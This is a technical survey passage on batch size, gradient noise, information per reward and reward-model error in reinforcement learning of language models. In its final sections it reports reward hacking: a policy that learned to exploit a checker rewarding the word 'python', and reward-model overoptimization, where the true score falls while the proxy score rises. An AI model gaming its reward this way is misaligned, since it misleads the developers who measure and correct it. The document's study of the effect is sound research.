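Li and colleagues also tried to measure the simple noise scale by comparing gradients from four rollouts with gradients from whole batches. The squared length of the whole-batch gradient was within 4% of what pure noise would produce, so they could not detect the true gradient. They concluded that the noise scale was above 60,000 rollouts at every checkpoint after the first few steps.

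With batches of 512 rollouts, each training step used 64 of them. The squared length of the noise in each step was on average over 900 times that of the true gradient, yet the policy improved over many steps. If the critical batch size equaled the noise scale, training with batches of even 8,192 rollouts, or 1,024 per step, should have needed very few extra rollouts in total to reach the same performance.

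### Why the critical batch size can be far below the noise scale

The 2018 analysis assumes that the learning rate is optimal at every batch size. The square-root rule instead sets the learning rate from the batch size, and the result may not be optimal.

Let $b$ be the number of rollouts per training step, let $\sigma^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ be the total variance, and let $\kappa\sqrt{b}$ be the learning rate. When noise dominates, a batch gradient has a length of about $\sigma/\sqrt{b}$. Adam roughly divides by this length, so the parameters move by $\kappa b/\sigma$ times the batch gradient. Substituting this for $\epsilon$ in the formula for one noisy step, and dividing by $b$, gives the expected fall in the loss per rollout:

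$$r(b) = \frac{\kappa |G|^2}{\sigma} - \frac{\kappa^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big(\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma) + b\,G^T H G\Big)$$

The noise enters through $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$, which does not depend on $b$, so it increases the loss by the same amount per rollout at every batch size. The term $b\,G^T H G$, which comes from the average step overshooting, grows with the batch. A larger batch covers the same distance in fewer, longer steps, which overshoot more on a curved loss.

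Li and colleagues derive a critical batch size from how quickly this term reduces progress. Per training step, it is

$$b^* = \frac{2\sigma |G|^2}{\kappa\, G^T H G} - B_{\text{noise}}$$

Multiplying by eight gives the critical size of the whole batch in their main experiments. The formula becomes easier to interpret if we compare $\kappa$ with $\kappa_{\text{best}}$, the value that gives the fastest progress when batches are very small. Maximizing $r(b)$ for small $b$ gives $\kappa_{\text{best}} = \sigma|G|^2/\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$, and therefore

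$$b^* = B_{\text{noise}}\left(\frac{2\kappa_{\text{best}}}{\kappa} - 1\right)$$

At the best learning rate, the critical batch size equals the noise scale, as in the 2018 analysis. It is three times the noise scale at half that learning rate, and a third of the noise scale at 1.5 times that rate. At twice the best rate, the critical batch size is zero, because the noise cancels all progress even with very small batches.

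According to this formula, raising the learning rate tenfold should reduce the critical batch size at least tenfold. In the experiments, the critical batch size did fall, but only about fivefold.

The formula also implies a much lower noise scale than the measured one. The run with the highest learning rate still improved, so its $\kappa$ must have been below $2\kappa_{\text{best}}$, and the lowest learning rate must have been below a fifth of its best value. The critical batch size at the lowest rate was about 1,160 rollouts per step, which would then require a curvature-weighted noise scale below 130 rollouts, but the measured simple noise scale was above 60,000. Uneven curvature can make the two noise scales differ, but a difference of more than 450-fold is hard to believe.

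Both calculations assume that the gradients and the curvature were the same at all three learning rates. They probably weren't, since a higher learning rate leads the parameters to different values. Each critical batch size also comes from only a few runs. So the derivation explains why a high noise scale does not guarantee that large batches are efficient, but we can't yet use it to predict the right batch size.

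### Collapse after a similar number of rollouts

Li and colleagues also trained policies without clipping, and most of these runs eventually collapsed. They counted a run as collapsed when its accuracy fell below half its earlier best, or when its gradient stayed unusually long. Training collapsed after 56 to 80 steps with batches of 4,096 rollouts, and after 648 steps with batches of 512. In both cases, the policy had trained on about 30,000 to 50,000 rollouts.

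They explain this by the average distance that the policy moves. Under the square-root rule, this distance is $\kappa|G|/\sigma$ per rollout, whatever the batch size. If a run fails once it has moved a certain distance in a consistent direction, the number of rollouts before failure is

$$N_{\text{fail}} = C\,\frac{\sqrt{b}}{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ is a constant for the model and task. At a fixed batch size, doubling the learning rate halves the number of rollouts before failure. If random noise caused the failure, doubling the learning rate would instead divide that number by four, because random movements partly cancel.

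Across 21 unclipped runs, the number of rollouts before failure fell roughly as the 0.7 power of the learning rate, which is closer to the exponent predicted for consistent movement (1) than for noise (2). Of the 18 runs that failed, 14 did so within a factor of 1.5 of the rollout count the formula predicted. However, the formula is unreliable for a single run. Two runs that differed only in random seed collapsed after about 86,000 and 26,000 rollouts.

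Clipping roughly doubled the number of rollouts before failure for batches of 512 and quadrupled it for batches of 4,096. Larger batches produce larger training steps, so more of their tokens reach the clipping limits. The slower learning also appeared with only one training step per batch, when clipping has no effect, so clipping did not cause it.

A model therefore learns more from each rollout with small batches, but large batches with clipping make training more stable. This suggests starting with small batches and switching to larger ones before the run becomes unstable. Li and colleagues trained with batches of 512 for the first 24,600 rollouts, then switched to 4,096 or 8,192 for the remaining three quarters of the run. Accuracy stayed close to that of the best fixed batch size, 1,536, and well above that of runs that used large batches throughout. Switching after 25,000, 49,000 or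 74,000 rollouts worked about equally well, but switching after 12,000 lost part of the early advantage.

### Early speed and final accuracy

The best batch size for a short run may not be the best for a long one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They described each run by fitting a curve to the model's success rate $R$ on held-out problems after an amount of computation $C$:

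$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^s}$$

Here, $R_0$ is the initial success rate, $A$ is the level the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the improvement, and $s$ controls the steepness.

With larger batches, the model improved more slowly at first but approached a higher final level. With smaller batches, its performance on separate benchmarks stopped improving early, even while it kept improving on held-out problems like those it trained on. Repeated runs with the same settings gave an error margin of about 0.02 for the fitted final level, $A$, so small differences in $A$ mean little.

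Small-batch runs in Li and colleagues' experiments collapsed late in training, which fits this pattern. At the two higher learning rates, batches of 512 led for most of training, but batches of 4,096 often finished with better accuracy. A noise floor that falls as the batch grows, as in the noisy quadratic model, would also make small batches level off earlier.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

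Developers can enlarge a GRPO batch by adding prompts or by sampling more responses per prompt. Over small ranges, the choice seems to make little difference. In the experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, learning curves were similar with 8 and 16 responses per prompt when the total number of responses was held fixed. Khatri and colleagues found the same for 8 to 32 responses per prompt.

Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range, from 8 to 2,048 responses per prompt, using three models and rewards of zero or one. They varied how a fixed budget of rollouts was split between prompts per batch, responses per prompt and training steps. As the budget grew, the best number of responses per prompt rose and then leveled off. For problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, it leveled off at about 512.

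For problems that the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number of rollouts per problem was lower. Some problems remain out of reach even with hundreds of attempts, and Cheng and colleagues argue that it is better to spend those rollouts on more training steps, which improve the model on problems it can sometimes solve. Smaller groups do have a drawback, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. If the chance of success is 3%, about 78% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, compared with 14% of groups of 64.

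Using more responses per problem made the model more consistent on the easier set, where all four of its test answers were correct more often. On the harder set, the model solved more problems at least once. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to reduced interference, which occurs when an update that improves performance on one problem worsens it on another. With more responses per problem, success rates improved more evenly across problems.

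In these comparisons, the number of prompts usually stayed at 32, so more responses per prompt also meant a larger batch, which could explain some of the benefit. To separate the two effects, Cheng and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a fixed total of 8,192 rollouts. On the easier problems, more prompts worked better in short runs, and more responses per prompt worked better in long ones. On the harder problems, the best division changed back and forth during training.

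The best number of responses per prompt also depends on how many training problems are available. With 6,000 problems, accuracy kept improving up to 512 responses per prompt, but with 500 problems, 256 worked best and 512 led to overfitting.

The argument about groups without a correct answer doesn't apply to RLHF, because a reward model gives almost every response a different score. A group of eight will nearly always contain some differences in score to learn from. When the responses are similar, though, those differences may mostly be errors in the reward model.

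### When the noise scale does not predict the best batch

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, tested the noise scale on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. Their algorithms learn to predict each action's future reward and train repeatedly on stored experience. Rybkin and colleagues estimated the noise scale from gradients on batches of 64 and 1,024 examples. Its average over training had little correlation with the best batch size.

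The best batch size depended more on how often the algorithm updated the network for each new data point. In the fitted formula for one task, it fell from 544 with one update per data point to 208 with eight. Rybkin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which smaller batches reduce because the network sees each stored example fewer times.

This result contradicts the 2018 theory less directly than it might seem to. Rybkin and colleagues looked for the batch size that needed the least data. Under the 2018 trade-off, that is always the smallest one, so the theory has no best batch size of this kind to predict. GRPO and PPO also reuse rollouts much less. Still, a policy trained repeatedly on the same rollouts or a small set of prompts could overfit in the same way, and measuring the noise scale would not reveal it.

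### Choosing a batch size

These experiments suggest testing batch sizes directly, with the noise scale as a rough guide to the range worth trying:

1. Tune the learning rate with a small batch, using each rollout only once. Hilton and colleagues consider the learning rate by far the most important setting.
2. Double the batch several times, multiplying Adam's learning rate by about 1.4 each time. For each size, count the rollouts needed to reach the same accuracy. If a larger batch needs more, retune its learning rate before rejecting it.
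3. Measure how many rollouts per hour the system can generate and train on at each size. Divide this speed by the number of rollouts needed, and choose the batch size with the highest result.
4. Start with 8 to 16 responses per prompt. For a long run on problems that the model already solves fairly often, test larger groups.
5. If the large batch is faster per hour but learns less from each rollout, begin with a smaller one and switch later.

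In the Qwen3-30B-A3B runs, for example, the system processed rollouts 1.41 times as fast with 1,024 prompts per batch as with 128, and training needed no more rollouts. With 2,048 prompts, it processed rollouts 1.30 times as fast as with 128, but training needed 1.6 times as many rollouts, so overall progress was only 0.81 times as fast.

The procedure can choose too small a batch if the target accuracy is too low. Small batches are often ahead early in training, so a short test will favor them even if they later level off or collapse. The target should be as close as possible to the accuracy the full run needs to reach. The test also has to use the same model, problems and number of training steps per batch as the full run, since a difference in any of these can change the critical batch size.

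Warning signs that work for video games may not work for language models. Hilton and colleagues, who studied video games, suggest a larger batch of experience if far fewer than 1% of ratios reach the clipping limits, and a lower learning rate if far more than 10% do. In Li and colleagues' language-model runs, clipping was already important for stability at learning rates where it affected only about 0.1% of tokens. In the large-batch runs, the 0.5% of tokens that clipping removed accounted for more than half of the gradient's length.

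In RLHF, it is also harder to tell when two runs have reached the same quality. The reward model's score is a poor target because a policy can raise it by exploiting the model's errors. New human comparisons between the two policies would be a better test, but distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% at two standard errors takes about 400 independent comparisons. Testing six batch sizes against a reference would take about 2,400, so some of the labeling budget would go to choosing the batch size instead of training the reward model.

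## How the signals compare in noise and in information

A policy gradient is the gradient that reinforcement learning uses to make sampled responses more or less likely, depending on their rewards. In published measurements of the gradient noise scale, policy gradients in language models are at least 250 times noisier per example than next-token prediction. Those measurements come from mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Nobody appears to have measured the noise scale of a reward model, or of a policy trained on a reward model's scores. Critical batch sizes, which matter more in practice, differ much less than noise scales do.

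### Noise side by side

An empty cell means that there seems to be no published measurement.

| Signal | Source | Model and stage | Quantity | Examples | Tokens | New human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | *OpenGNS* | GPT-style, up to 1 billion parameters, end of 20 billion tokens | Simple noise scale | 120–240 sequences of 4,096 tokens | 0.5–1 million | 0 |
| Next-token prediction | Merrill and colleagues | OLMo 1B, after 503 billion tokens | Critical batch size | 4,096 sequences | 16.8 million | 0 |
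| Reward-model training, human comparisons | | | Simple noise scale | | | |
| Policy gradient, automatic check | Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after the first few steps | Simple noise scale | Over 60,000 rollouts | Up to 184 million for 60,000 rollouts | 0 |
| Policy gradient, automatic check | Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, early part of the run | Critical batch size per training step | 240–1,160 rollouts | Up to 0.7–3.6 million | 0 |
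| Policy gradient, automatic check | *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Largest batch that needed no extra rollouts | 8,192 rollouts | | 0 |
| Policy gradient, reward model | | | Simple noise scale | | | 0 |

Converting rollouts to tokens gives only a rough figure, because it depends on response length. Li and colleagues limited responses to 3,072 tokens, so 60,000 rollouts would contain at most about 184 million tokens. If every response reached that limit, the noise scale of the policy gradient, measured in tokens, would be 180 to 370 times the pretraining figure. If the average response had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 60 million and the ratio would be 60 to 120. All of these ratios could be too low, because 60,000 is only a lower bound.

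Li and colleagues' estimated critical batch sizes of 1,900 to 9,300 rollouts are for whole batches, which they split into eight training steps. Each step's share is at most 3.6 million tokens, less than the 16.8 million that OLMo 1B could use in one step. The 30-billion-parameter model used 8,192 rollouts in a single step without learning less from each, so the useful batch size also varies a lot within reinforcement learning. The simple noise scale underestimated the critical batch size for OLMo and greatly overestimated it for the small Qwen model, so the 250-fold ratio is a poor guide to how large a batch to use.

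The models and training stages also differ. A noise scale rises as a model approaches the minimum of its loss, so the noise scale of a GPT model after 20 billion tokens of text isn't directly comparable with that of a mathematics model a few dozen steps into reinforcement learning. For one GPT model, *OpenGNS* found that changing only the learning rate, by factors of 8 and 16, changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. The losses aren't equivalent either, because GRPO divides each response's advantage (its reward minus the average reward of its group) by the spread of rewards within the group, which changes both the average gradient and its variance. A clean comparison would compute both gradients on the same weights, and nobody seems to have done this.

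The best evidence for human preferences is the *WorldPM* batch-size test on forum votes, which suggested a noise scale of at least several thousand comparisons. At about 2,000 tokens per pair, 5,000 comparisons would be 10 million tokens. That is more than the pretraining figure and less than the policy-gradient figure, but I wouldn't put much weight on it.

### Bits per answer

The signals can also be compared by the maximum amount of information each could give the model, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

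Suppose the model gives probability $p$ to the right answer. Revealing that answer, as next-token prediction does at every position, conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits. A pass or fail on the model's own attempt conveys at most the binary entropy of $p$ on average:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Chance of the right answer | Revealed answer | Pass or fail, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
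| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

On average, a revealed answer conveys at least as much information as a pass or fail, since anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether the attempt was correct. The pass or fail appears to convey more in the last row only because the middle column covers just the case where the model's top answer was right. A well-calibrated model that is 90% sure will be wrong one time in ten, and the revealed answer then conveys at least 3.3 bits.

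The gap is largest at low pass rates, where training from scratch would spend most of its time. Going from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 takes 4.7 tenfold rises. If each takes about the same amount of computation, as a power law would imply, then most of the computation goes to the first four, during which a pass or fail conveys less than half a bit. This is a good reason to pretrain first and to choose problems that the model sometimes solves. For its Qwen3-30B-A3B runs, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* left out problems that the model always or never solved and favored those with pass rates near 50%.

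A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label conveys at most one bit, and noise reduces that amount. If a labeler matches the majority with probability $p$ and nothing else is known about the pair, the label conveys $1 - H(p)$ bits about what the majority prefers, where $H$ is the binary entropy function. InstructGPT's labeler agreement implies a $p$ of 84% if all pairs are equally hard, which gives 0.37 bits per label. At 55%, a label conveys only 0.007 bits.

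These ceilings imply that human preference datasets contain far less information than pretraining data. A ranking of nine responses has 362,880 possible orders, so it conveys at most 18.5 bits, even though it yields 36 comparisons. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings conveyed at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. At one bit per token, one pretraining batch of 2.1 million tokens contains more than three times as much.

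### Bits per unit of computation

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) uses this count to estimate the information gained per unit of computation. A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 conveys at most 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and a model late in pretraining gets about 3. A reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before it receives a pass-or-fail result, which conveys at most one bit, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents that write a million tokens per task, this limit is a hundred times lower. The essay concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

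By the same count, a comparison of two responses totaling 2,000 tokens provides at most 0.0005 bits per token. Reward-model training would then provide several thousand times less information per token than pretraining, a smaller gap than for long reasoning tasks.

The pretraining figure in the ratio is probably too high, because much of the surprise in text is unpredictable and teaches a model nothing lasting. Under the scaling law Schaipp quotes, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has only about 0.2 bits per token left to learn. That is still about 2,000 times the ceiling for a 10,000-token rollout. The essay checks its 3-bit figure against the rough size of GPT-4, which it puts at a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. This works out to about 3 bits of storage per token, but only if every bit of memory is usable. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without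 Regret* (2025) cites a finding that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would reduce the figure to 0.2 bits per token.

*LoRA Without Regret* also argues the reinforcement learning side more carefully. A basic policy-gradient update multiplies the advantage by the direction that would make the sampled response more likely. That direction depends only on the policy and the response, so all of the update's information about the reward comes from the advantage. An advantage that can take $k$ different values conveys at most $\log_2 k$ bits, regardless of model size or response length, and it conveys none if every attempt fails.

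A reward model's score can take many values, so this bound is looser in RLHF, but the extra bits are information about the reward model. Once that model is frozen, scoring more rollouts adds no information about people beyond what was already in its pretraining and the comparisons it was trained on.

The Oxford essay estimates the maximum information available to a model, not how much the model learns. It also notes that some tasks allow partial credit, and that a bit of information about success may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. The essay attributes the success of reinforcement learning to its teaching narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches thousands of subjects at once.

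### A lower curve or a flatter one

It's tempting to conclude that reinforcement learning must also run into diminishing returns sooner. A constant inefficiency doesn't imply this. Suppose performance grows as $a + b\log C$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. If a second method gets only $1/k$ as much from the same computation, its performance is

$$a + b\log(C/k) = (a - b\log k) + b\log C$$

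The curve is lower, but its slope is still $b$. Ten times as much computation brings the same improvement as before, even if $k$ is a million.

The slope changes only if the inefficiency grows during training, which longer responses could cause. Suppose response length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far. Total computation then grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation produces only 10 times as many rollouts, and the slope halves. Responses got longer during training in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments. Rising pass rates could also flatten the curve, since a model that nearly always passes gets little information from each pass, but developers can counter this by switching to harder problems.

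### Why fewer bits do not always mean more noise

The number of bits in an outcome limits how much the model can learn from it. The noise scale depends on how consistent the gradients are across examples, so either quantity can change without the other.

In next-token prediction, the noise scale can rise while the bits per token stay constant. In the earlier example of two equally likely continuations, the noise scale rose from 25 tokens to 2,500 as the model's probabilities improved from 60% and 40% to 51% and 49%, but the next token conveyed about one bit in both cases. The loss that the model could still remove fell by the same factor, from 0.029 bits to 0.00029, so noise and *learnable* bits are closely related here. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) likewise predicts that the noise scale of a whole network should be inversely proportional to its reducible loss,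 and that the critical batch size should therefore grow roughly as the sixth root of training computation. The measurements of Zhang, Morwani and colleagues imply a somewhat faster rise, close to the fourth root.

In reinforcement learning, a one-bit reward can produce gradients with almost any amount of noise. Suppose a policy has a single parameter that controls only its chance of success, currently 50%. If the update subtracts the pass rate from each reward, a success and a failure raise the parameter by the same amount, because making failure less likely makes success more likely. Every rollout gives the same gradient, so the noise scale is zero. If the policy also makes a thousand wording choices that don't affect success, the reward still conveys one bit, but each update also randomly changes the probabilities of all those choices.

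Wei, Pu and colleagues measured this effect in simulated control tasks that gave a single reward at the end (*To Critic Or Not To Critic*, 2026). When they lengthened episodes of a running robot from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 episodes to 4,032. In a simpler pendulum-balancing task, it rose from 13 to 533. They also proved that, if the reward is bounded and the average gradient doesn't shrink, the noise scale grows at most in proportion to episode length.

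A critic, which predicts future reward partway through an episode, can reduce the noise without adding any reward. In the robot task, PPO, which uses a critic, had a lower noise scale than GRPO in 66 of 90 comparisons on the same policies. But PPO's average gradient was less accurate because the critic's predictions were imperfect.

### Training with very few parameters

If reinforcement learning conveys so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds a small trainable correction to each. At rank 1, the smallest setting, each correction is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the corrections have about 3 million trainable parameters in total.

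When models were rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems, rank-1 training reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning on larger datasets, low-rank training fell behind training the whole model after a number of steps that depended on the rank, apparently because it had reached its capacity.

The result is consistent with the bit count but is only a weak test of it. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 correction could hold about 6 million bits, so it would have had enough capacity even if the model had learned almost 19 bits from every attempt.

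Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). Their method adds fixed random changes, built from the main directions of the model's weight matrices, and trains only the strength of each change. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics problems, again rewarding correct answers.

| Trainable parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
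|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each hold 208 bits. Training could provide up to 90,000 bits (at most one bit per attempt, with four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes), so the final update can have kept at most about 0.2% of that amount.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. The untrained model scores 76% in the paper's main results but 88.2% on the same problems in another table, which takes its baseline from earlier work. Up to 12 of the 15 points could therefore come from something like the prompt or the answer format. The results on a wider set of six benchmarks are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training the whole model raised it to 55.2%.

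The results clearly depended mostly on the base model. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for similar results, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. They suggest the knowledge was already in the model and training mainly changed the style, for example by making answers longer. A few bits of information can be enough to select a behavior already in the model, even if teaching it from scratch would take billions of bits.

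### Noise relative to which objective

Capacity can't explain why supervised fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning with 13 parameters, because both methods had the same 208 bits. Reinforcement learning found parameter values that scored 91%. Supervised fine-tuning could have reached the same values, but training on its loss led to different ones.

This supports a common reply to the bit count, which is that most of what next-token prediction teaches is irrelevant to any particular task, while the few bits in a reward bear directly on it. Morris and colleagues make a version of this argument. A written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model trained to imitate it has to learn the wording along with the reasoning. When a model is trained on rewards instead, the features that lead to success correlate with the reward, and the effects of the others cancel out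 over many attempts.

The speed of reinforcement learning also fits this explanation, but speed alone can't confirm it. When trained with the largest batches, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached about 77% on competition problems in 6 to 12 training steps, but a pretrained model that needed only a small change would also improve this quickly.

The *average* policy gradient points toward higher reward, but in Li and colleagues' runs the noise in each step was far larger than that average. One version of the reply therefore goes too far in treating the reward bit as pure signal. "Noise" is also a misleading word for what next-token prediction teaches about other things. A larger batch averages out random noise, but it doesn't average out a gradient that consistently points toward better imitation of someone's wording.

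It also matters whose text the model imitates. Suppose a model answers each problem several times and then trains with next-token prediction on all of its correct answers. At the first step, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct response $y$ and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability the policy gives to that response. This is exactly the policy gradient for a pass-or-fail reward. The two methods then differ in noise, not in aim. Subtracting the pass rate $p$ as a baseline multiplies the variance by about $1-p$ if correct and incorrect responses have gradients of similar length, which halves it at a 50% pass rate and cuts it tenfold at 90%. So if reinforcement learning beats training on a model's own correct answers, irrelevant tokens can't be the whole reason, since both methods include them. Lower variance and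 fresher rollouts are more likely explanations. The argument about irrelevant bits applies better to text that other people or models wrote, which is what the supervised runs with 13 parameters used.

The reply also assumes that the reward measures the real objective. In mathematics, checking the final answer comes close to this. In RLHF, the reward is a model's estimate of what some labelers preferred, and training follows the estimate's systematic errors as closely as it follows the parts that are right.

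Wei and colleagues provide a way to measure aim and noise separately. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between a method's average gradient and the true gradient of the objective, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If $\nu$ is the method's noise scale, the expected similarity for a batch of $B$ examples is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Larger batches reduce the effect of $\nu$ but cannot raise the similarity above $c$. In the robot task, Wei and colleagues estimated $\nu$ and $c$ once, at a batch size of 65,536, and used them to predict the similarity at six smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003.

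As an example based on the first table, suppose next-token prediction has a noise scale of 240 sequences and a similarity of 0.1 to the task gradient, while the policy gradient has a noise scale of 60,000 rollouts and a similarity of 1. The next-token gradient would then be closer in direction to the task's true gradient for batches below about 360 examples, and the policy gradient would be closer for larger batches. If the similarity of next-token prediction were below about 0.06, the policy gradient would be better at every batch size. Nobody seems to know whether the similarity for real text is above or below that value, and it presumably differs between web pages and worked solutions.

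A direct test would estimate the true task gradient of one partly trained model from a very large number of rollouts, then compare it with the gradients from web text, written solutions and ordinary batches of rollouts. Wei and colleagues used about two million episodes for their reference gradient. With a noise scale of 60,000, an estimate from two million rollouts would have an expected similarity of 0.985 to the true gradient. This is about 20 times as many rollouts as Li and colleagues used in a standard run, which would take a lot of compute but is feasible for a small model.

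The same test would be much harder for human preferences, because people would have to judge the rollouts. If the noise scale were again 60,000, a reference built from 60,000 judged rollouts would have a similarity of only about 0.71. Disagreement between labelers would increase the number of rollouts needed to reach a given similarity.

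## How label error passes from the reward model into the policy

With more rollouts, the policy gradient in RLHF gets closer to the gradient of the frozen reward model's score, including the score's errors. Those errors depend partly on which labelers happened to compare which responses. The errors from label noise would vary randomly from one reward model to another if developers trained many on different sets of labels, but a training run normally uses only one reward model, so its errors are a fixed bias for the policy.

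### Two responses in the wrong order

Suppose a policy answers a question in one of two ways, A and B, equally often, and 60% of people prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward of A is then 0.4 higher than that of B. If five people compare the two answers, there is a 32% chance that most of them pick B. If exactly three pick B, a reward model fitted only to these labels wrongly scores B 0.4 higher than A.

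The policy now trains on those scores. Suppose the wording of each rollout also shifts its score at random, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often a single update makes A more likely when half the rollouts in the batch give each answer.

| Rollouts in the batch | Reward model has the order right | Reward model has the order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 16 | 79% | 21% |
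| 64 | 95% | 5% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With the reversed reward model, a batch of 16 still moves the policy toward the better answer a fifth of the time, but only because the estimate is imprecise. A batch of 256 almost never does. If training continues, the policy ends up always answering B, and its average true reward falls by 0.2.

More labels would have helped, since with 101 labels the chance of a wrong majority is only about 2%. New labels at every step would also have helped. If a different person compared A and B each time, 60% of the labels would favor A and the policy would drift slowly toward A.

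Experiments with automatic checks (RLVR) show a similar difference between random and repeatable errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in these checks and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. If a check passes a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and fails a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average learning signal is multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, the counterpart of $1-2\varepsilon$ for flipped comparisons. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76% on a mathematics benchmark when trained with clean rewards and 72% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped.

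Errors that depend on the response can do much more damage, because the policy can learn to trigger them. In another surveyed study, the check wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. A frozen reward model's errors are also repeatable, because it gives the same response the same score each time.

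### Which errors the policy picks up

A reversed pair does little harm if the policy hardly ever writes one of the two responses. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified policy with exact gradients. If the responses share no features, the logit of response $y$ grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. In the example, the logit of B grows at a rate of 0.1 when the policy gives each answer half the time. If the policy answered B only 1% of the time, the rate would be 0.004. Shang and colleagues prove that errors confined to sufficiently rare responses barely change the policy over a limited period of training. Some errors even help. Scoring a mediocre but common response too low can keep the policy from settling on it before it finds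 a better one.

Label noise can also shrink the gaps between scores while keeping them in the right order, as random flips did in Shen and colleagues' tests. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), keeping the true order is sufficient for the policy to improve. But smaller gaps can slow the improvement. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that as the variance of the scores falls, the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Halving every gap cuts the variance to a quarter and raises this minimum time by a factor of about 1.6. GRPO's division by the spread of scores should partly compensate.

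A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons only partly predicts how well a policy trained with it will do. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one, if the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's likely responses.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

A policy with thousands of possible responses, instead of only two, can first improve and then get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized the policy against a proxy and could score any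 response with the gold model, which would have been far too expensive with human labelers.

They optimized with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy unchanged. With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new one concentrates on responses the old one rarely wrote. For best-of-$n$, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

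$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ allows more optimization before the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

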